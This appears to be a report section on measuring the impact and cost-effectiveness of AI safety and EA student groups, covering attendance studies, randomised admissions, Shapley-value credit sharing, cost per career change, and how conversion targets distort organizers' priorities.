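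The questions covered attitudes as well as behaviour such as going to events, volunteering and applying for jobs. Fodor and Tidmarsh then compared the change among attendees with the change among non-attendees, a method called difference in differences. This method allows the groups to start at different levels. Attendees, for example, began with about 13 friends in the movement and non-attendees with about 5. But it assumes that the two groups would have changed by similar amounts if nobody had attended. Across 20 measures, the only significant difference was in donations, which Fodor and Tidmarsh attributed to a few large donors who give once a year. For most measures, they could rule out effects above about 20%.

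Readers raised some good objections:

- The sample was small. One commenter calculated that if the conference had shifted answers by 0.2 points on the survey's scales, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. It would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance.
- Averages can hide rare, large effects. A member of CEA's events team said that its conferences aim at concrete changes of plan, and that much of the value probably comes from a few people.
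- Regular attendees may be as likely to be losing interest as gaining it, so a conference that kept them involved would appear to do nothing. Tidmarsh and Fodor's side of the argument was that engagement should then have been higher in the six months after the conference than in the six months before.

The second objection matters most for student groups. If the conference had led two of the 38 attendees to change careers, the averages would hardly have changed. The study is decent evidence that the typical attendee didn't change much, but we can't infer much from it about whether the conference was worth holding.

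No AI safety university group appears to have published a comparison of this kind, although many have what they would need to run one. A group with more applicants than places could rank them, admit the strongest, and draw lots among those near the cut-off. A year or two later, it would look up what everyone in the draw was doing. Commenters on the conference study, discussing a similar scheme, noted that borderline applicants may not respond like the strongest ones and that rejection can discourage people. The risk of discouraging people matters less where the group has to reject some applicants anyway.

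The main obstacle is sample size. If 10% of admitted applicants later got safety jobs, compared with 5% of those who lost the draw, a group would need about 435 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A group that drew lots among 20 applicants a year would need more than 40 years to recruit that many. If 45 such groups pooled their applicants, they would have enough people after one year and could have an answer two years later. Some applicants who lost the draw would take an online course instead, so the comparison would measure what a local group adds to the alternatives, which is arguably what a funder wants to know.

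Trials like this are feasible. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work in animal protection, ran randomised trials of two services that resemble what student groups offer: a one-hour careers call and an online course of about nine weeks. It registered both designs in advance. Because of problems with the method, it treated the results as only tentative evidence that both services helped.

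### When several programmes claim the same person

Even if each programme estimates its own impact correctly, adding the estimates together can count the same career change more than once. One researcher, commenting on the evaluation of AI Safety Camp, described leaving a job to do the camp, taking an introductory course alongside it, and then doing two rounds of MATS before getting funding for independent research. Suppose this person would have given up if any one of the three programmes had been missing. Each programme could then correctly report that it caused one career change, but the reports would add up to three.

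*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* works through a case with four organizations and concludes that the paradox is only apparent. Each claim correctly states what would have been lost without that organization, but it is a mistake to add the claims together.

To make the credit add up to one career change, Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a method from game theory. The method treats the three programmes as arriving in a random order and gives credit for the whole career change to the last one, which completes the set. Each programme comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

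The method also handles the opposite problem, where no one counts a career change. Suppose a student did some of a university group's program and some of an online course, and could have learned the basics equally well from either. Removing just one would have made no difference, so both should report zero and the career change goes uncounted. Sempere compares this to calculus, which Newton and Leibniz would each have invented without the other. Shapley shares give each of them half the credit.

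| What the career required | Career changes each could claim alone | Total claimed | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp, course and MATS | 1 each | 3 | 1/3 each |
| Either the group or an online course | 0 each | 0 | 1/2 each |
| MATS, plus either the group or an online course | MATS 1, the others 0 | 1 | MATS 2/3, the others 1/6 each |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a student group, because introductory material is easy to find elsewhere and research fellowship places are scarce.

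Shapley shares depend on who is counted as a contributor. The student's own effort was also necessary, and counting the student would reduce the shares of the three programmes in the first row to a quarter each. Adding a supervisor and a funder would reduce them to a sixth. Someone also has to judge what would have happened with every possible combination of contributors, which means 64 combinations for six contributors. The commenter from MATS thought that dividing credit this way was often hard, and suggested judging each programme by how well it does its own part of the job. An organizer of AI Safety Camp disagreed, because people don't move through the programmes in a fixed order.

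Funders most often have to decide whether to keep one group going while everything else stays the same. For that decision, the right figure is the number of career changes that would not have happened without the group, even if it is zero. Dividing credit for each career change among the programmes involved is better for judging the field as a whole, because their results can overlap. For example, a student who takes a group's course and then does SPAR can appear in two sets of results that Coefficient Giving has paid for. A group can show this overlap with little extra work by listing, next to each career it claims, the other programmes that person went through.

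## Working out cost per result, and what happens when conversions become a target

A group that caused two career changes has done well if it spent $5,000, and perhaps badly if it spent $500,000. Calculating cost per result means deciding which costs to include and which result to divide them by, and either decision can change which of two groups looks better.

### Adding up the costs

Here is a year's spending for an invented group, A.

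| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Food at courses, talks and socials | $5,000 |
| Rooms and equipment | $1,000 |
| Organizers' stipends | $6,000 |
| Unpaid organizer time (600 hours at $20) | $12,000 |
| Share of central support | $3,000 |
| Total | $27,000 |

The group's treasurer would probably report only the first three lines, which come to $12,000. The last line is the group's share of a mentoring organization's spending. If that organization spends $300,000 a year helping 100 groups, each group's share is $3,000.

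Unpaid time is the largest cost here and the easiest to leave out. EA Estonia's *Running a weekend-long introductory course* gives a cost of €23.63 per participant, which is €378 for food, ads and transport divided by 16 people. EA Estonia notes that the venues were free and the organizers and facilitators worked unpaid. If they worked 60 hours in total and their time is worth €20 an hour, the cost per participant rises to about €99.

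The hourly rate is a judgement too. At $35 an hour, A's total would be $36,000. Even that is too low if the organizers would otherwise have been doing good safety research.

These figures exclude what other programmes spent on the same people. If one of A's members later goes through MATS, the $27,000 doesn't include the cost of that training. A's cost per placement may therefore be a small part of the total cost of producing a researcher.

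### Two groups with the same budget

Group B also costs $27,000. It draws bigger crowds than A but has fewer engaged members and placements.

| Result | A | B | Cost per result, A | Cost per result, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendances | 400 | 900 | $67.50 | $30 |
| Engaged members | 9 | 6 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Placements | 3 | 2 | $9,000 | $13,500 |
| Counterfactual career changes | 0.8 | 1.5 | $33,750 | $18,000 |

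Group B is cheaper per attendance and per counterfactual career change, while Group A is cheaper per engaged member and per placement. The comparison of counterfactual changes depends on organizers' guesses about their own influence. A's organizers think they made little difference to their three placements and put their shares of the credit at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, while B's put theirs at 0.9 and 0.6. If A's organizers had put 0.5 for all three, the groups would have tied at $18,000 per counterfactual change. A could also come out cheaper by leaving out its unpaid time and central support, which would cut its figure to $15,000.

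The placement row involves no guesses about causes, but the numbers are tiny. A's three placements in a year are compatible with an underlying rate of about 0.6 to 8.8 a year (the 95% interval for a Poisson count), so its true cost per placement could be from about $3,100 to $44,000. B's could be from about $3,700 to $111,000. One year of placements is too little data to tell which group is better value.

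A funder deciding whether to keep a group going should still divide the group's cost by the number of counterfactual career changes, using a low and a high estimate. Organizers choosing between activities mid-year can't wait for those career changes to happen, so cost per engaged member is probably the best measure available to them.

Whichever result a group chooses, it should measure costs and results for the same students, just as it has to track a single year's intake to calculate a conversion rate.

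### What organizations have published

Student groups rarely publish their costs. *Cost-effectiveness of the introductory EA program and 80,000 Hours* calls for CEA and national, city and university groups to report costs alongside benefits. The most complete figures come from organizations with paid staff.

Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* puts the total cost of its six-month programme at $229,726, including salaries. That is about $11,000 for each of the 21 people who finished, and about $10,000 for each unit of its score for counterfactual career contribution. The cost per unit depends heavily on how staff assessed a few people, because about four people account for most of the 22.8 units. Suppose each of the four went from a score of 1 to a 10 and staff credited the programme with half of the change, so that together they contributed 18 units. If staff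 had credited it with a tenth instead, the total would fall to 8.4 units and the cost per unit would rise to about $27,000.

EA Netherlands' cost per course graduate depends on which spending is counted. *2025 in Review and Plans for 2026* (Herbert and mariekedev, 2026) reports spending of about €197,000 over a grant period and 87 people completing the introductory course in 2025. Dividing all the spending by the number of graduates gives about €2,260 each, but the money also supported a co-working office, around 16 local groups and an evaluation. Counting only the €18,000 spent on marketing gives about €207 per graduate, but leaves out the staff who ran the course. The published budget doesn't split the €135,000 in staff costs by activity. If a third of that went to the course, staff time and marketing together cost about €720 per graduate.

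Completions rose by 51, from 36 the year before. If the marketing spending was all new and caused the entire rise, each additional graduate cost about €350. A funder needs this figure to decide whether to pay for more advertising, but would need to compare the whole budget with everything the organization does to decide whether to close it.

CEA avoids some of these problems by comparing growth in costs with growth in participation. At the middle two levels of engagement it tracks, the number of people rose by 25% in 2025, while costs fell by 7% at one level and rose by 3% at the other. Cost per person therefore fell by about 26% and 18%, respectively. At the earliest level, costs rose by between 24% and 59%, depending on how much of its marketing CEA counts, so cost per person stayed flat or rose by about a quarter.

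Open Philanthropy made its own estimates for student groups but kept them private. Bergal and Zabel said the estimates included sensitive judgements about the value of particular kinds of work and about how funding would be split between causes. The estimates were also rough and potentially hard to understand. Zabel gave one example, in which raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a very strong group, rather than a median one, 5 percentage points more likely.

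For an organizer who works 10 hours a week for 30 weeks, that raise costs $4,500. Giving it to 20 organizers would cost $90,000 and produce one more very strong group. Zabel thought a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong group. If a median group has four and a very strong group has ten, Open Philanthropy would be paying $15,000 for each extra strong member.

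The 5 points are hypothetical, and organizers disagree about whether pay has any such effect. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), Dave, who had recently resigned as president of Columbia's EA group, wrote that being paid did not make him take the role more seriously. The head of CEA's university groups team replied that pay had made it possible to spend time on a group instead of part-time jobs.

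### The Center for AI Safety's model

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) gives the most detailed public estimate for an AI safety group. It models a hypothetical group, a blend of well-funded ones at top universities, that spends $350,000. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist.

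The estimate changes a lot as the model takes in more factors.

| Factors included | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Costs and number of students | 520 |
| Plus the chance of becoming a researcher, and of which type | 470 |
| Plus ability and relevance of the research | 2,800 |
| Plus productivity, people leaving the field, and a 20% yearly discount on later research | 140 |

The final figure is 50 research years for the $350,000, which is $7,000 per research year, or about 143 research years per $1 million. For the same $1 million, undergraduate research stipends produce 340 research years, paying talented scientists to switch to safety for a year produces 170, and a summer course for undergraduates produces 19.

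These figures aren't precise enough to choose between groups. The Center for AI Safety calls the inputs "first-pass guesses" and says it doesn't necessarily endorse the numbers fully. Switching between two plausible views about which research is relevant could change the result a thousandfold. The model also covers only technical research, so a member who goes to work on AI policy in a state legislature adds nothing to the result.

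It is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. The student group ranks first of the four student programmes at a very high discount rate and ties for last at a very low one. A high rate favours it because some of its members are PhD students who will soon be doing research. Organizers who think the next few years matter most therefore have a reason to recruit more PhD students.

Estimates from different models can also look comparable when they aren't. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin put the cost of each new researcher at about $30,000. Replying to a reader, Arb Research assumed that a new researcher would do ten quality-adjusted, discounted years of work, which gives 333 years per $1 million. But with a 20% yearly discount, even an endless career of average work starting today is worth only about five discounted years. Using five years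 instead of ten gives 167 years per $1 million, not far from the student group's 140.

### How a conversion target changes the work

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded for raising it. A funder of student groups wants more people doing useful safety work, but it can't see that for years. It can see conversions much sooner, so it praises or funds the organizers who report the most. Some of the easiest ways to raise conversions add little useful work, and organizers gradually spend more of their time on them, even when no one is cheating. New groups then copy the groups with the best numbers.

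Suppose an organizer has ten hours left in the term. One hour with a student like Ines, who already wants to work in the field, has a 90% chance of getting her to count as an engaged member. A very able sceptic would need all ten hours and would have only a 30% chance of counting as one, but no one else is going to talk to her. Spending the time on ten students like Ines would bring in nine engaged members on average and cause almost no career changes. Spending it on the sceptic would bring in an average of 0.3 engaged members and might cause nearly as many career changes. An organizer trying to meet a conversion target would always choose the ten students like Ines.

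Time with students like Ines has some value, since good advice may get them into the field sooner, but the target gives the organizer no reason to ask whether it will.

Most public accounts of this kind of pressure come from EA groups, and they mix observation with conjecture. Dave describes asking five participants in the last week of a course which problem they thought most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health, and two, neither with a background in AI, said AI safety. He pushed those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. Later he ran a retreat for students from four universities. It went well socially, but he felt he had failed because he had not convinced anyone to take EA seriously, even though he knew that wasn't necessarily the goal.

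Those are Dave's own actions and feelings, but his description of groups as "factories" for people who worry about existential risk generalizes from Columbia and from conversations with organizers at other selective American universities. A commenter replied that two people out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, and suggested checking whether they could explain their reasons in their own words. Dave also suspects that he overestimates how much facilitators influence students, because those who get heavily involved mostly held similar views already. If so, groups put less pressure on students than he feared, and also cause fewer of the conversions they count.

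Dave also doesn't say that a funder set him a numerical target. He felt he should run a retreat because that was what good organizers did. His account suggests that the approval of other organizers can be enough to shift a group's priorities, but it isn't evidence about the effects of formal targets.

Pressure can also put people off. Three participants in Future Academy told Impact Academy about difficult experiences with an organizer, and became less inclined to engage with the EA community. One of them felt the organizer was too pushy with EA ideas. Someone who leaves after one talk has little reason to explain why. Critics of EA groups argued in 2022 that groups would mainly lose independent-minded people, who question arguments and take longer to persuade. That is plausible but hard to test, because groups have almost no records of the people they put off.

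A group can also reward agreement instead of ability. Students can show interest within a few weeks by attending events and repeating the right conclusions, while research talent or good judgement takes much longer to see. Dave says that EA circles rewarded him socially for saying he cared about AI safety. Another former organizer, commenting on his post, was sure they could get CEA funding by pretending to prioritize AI safety. The head of CEA's university groups team replied that roughly the most common reason CEA declines to support a group is that its organizers agree with the ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. Interviewers test for this by raising counterarguments, though they still make mistakes.

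Definitions are even easier to stretch. If group A started counting every course graduate as an engaged member, its count might rise from 9 to 25 and its cost per engaged member might fall from $3,000 to $1,080, even though the group itself hadn't changed.

Conversion targets also discourage slow routes into the field. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, found that its most valuable career changes came after a median delay of two years, and that usually none came within the first year. A student who spends those two years on a demanding degree may be the group's best result but adds nothing to this year's count. An organizer who needs a conversion by May has a reason to recommend a three-month fellowship instead.

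CEA has acknowledged some of these dangers. It has asked organizers not to "naively optimize" for its targets, and in 2024 it conceded that some organizers had been overzealous, but thought its groups were now a long way from that. It later said it had held back programmes it judged unready to expand and kept the same admissions bar for its main conferences.

Holding programmes back is better evidence of restraint than a warning, because it reduces the growth CEA can report. But CEA is describing its own conduct, and its restraint doesn't show how a student organizer will react to a target of eight new highly engaged people a year. The reaction probably depends on whom CEA praises and funds when one group reports twelve and another reports four with a good explanation.

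Going back to counting events or attendance wouldn't solve the problem. EA Netherlands aimed to hold four events that would bring in people from outside its existing networks, with an average attendance of at least 15. It held six and beat both targets, but Herbert and mariekedev judged that only one of the six had succeeded in bringing in new people. At that event, 54% of attendees were new to EA, compared with 9% at a series of co-working days on AI safety.

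### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest protection is to track several measures that are hard to raise together. EA Netherlands' course grew quickly through Instagram advertising, and the share of complete newcomers rose from 41% to 64%. Over the same period, its net promoter score (the share of keen recommenders minus the share of detractors) fell from +62 to +46, and then to +38 in January 2026. Anyone looking only at completions would have missed both the wider reach and the falling enthusiasm. But a group with six measures can usually find one that makes it look good, so organizers should choose the main measure before the year starts and report the others even when the results are poor.

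Outside checks make it harder to stretch definitions. If a group claims 40 engaged members over several years and 8 of them don't meet its threshold, an outsider who checks 10 records at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 8. Organizers from another university could do this in an afternoon, with the members' permission. They could also ask a few members to explain the arguments for and against working on AI safety, which would help separate understanding from agreement.

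Finding out what members credit for their career changes takes more work. EA Netherlands hired independent researchers to interview 24 people, without telling the interviewers which organization they were evaluating. Eighteen of the 24 linked EA Netherlands' activities to concrete changes in their career or education. The organization spent €20,000 on evaluation, about a tenth of its budget, and this study was only part of that. A student group can't afford anything similar alone, but Impact Academy suggests that several organizations share an evaluator.

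Comparison groups can be cheaper. Impact Academy offered $20 gift cards to 30 of its best rejected applicants, and 14 answered its survey, so the cards cost at most $280. It concluded that the rejected applicants' final career scores were about 40% lower than those of the people it admitted. But this compares a total for 25 admitted people with a total for rejected applicants scaled to 21 people, and the gap per person is about 30%. Impact Academy also scored both groups itself and warns that it is biased. An outsider could have scored the answers without knowing who had been admitted.

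Reporting failures takes almost no effort, but a group can lose its funding for it. Herbert and mariekedev's verdict on the six events comes from a grant renewal application, where they had every reason to report only "six events, target four". If funders punish such honesty, groups will soon stop reporting failures. Funders could instead ask every group to name one activity it has dropped and explain why, and treat a blank answer as a bad sign.

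Delayed follow-up is the best protection against hurried commitments, because someone who only said the right things in May will probably not be working in the field two years later. The funder has to decide whether to renew before then, so it can base that decision on the early measures and check them against the delayed results later. If a group's engaged members are no more likely than its other course graduates to be working in AI safety after three years, the group should change its threshold for counting someone as engaged.
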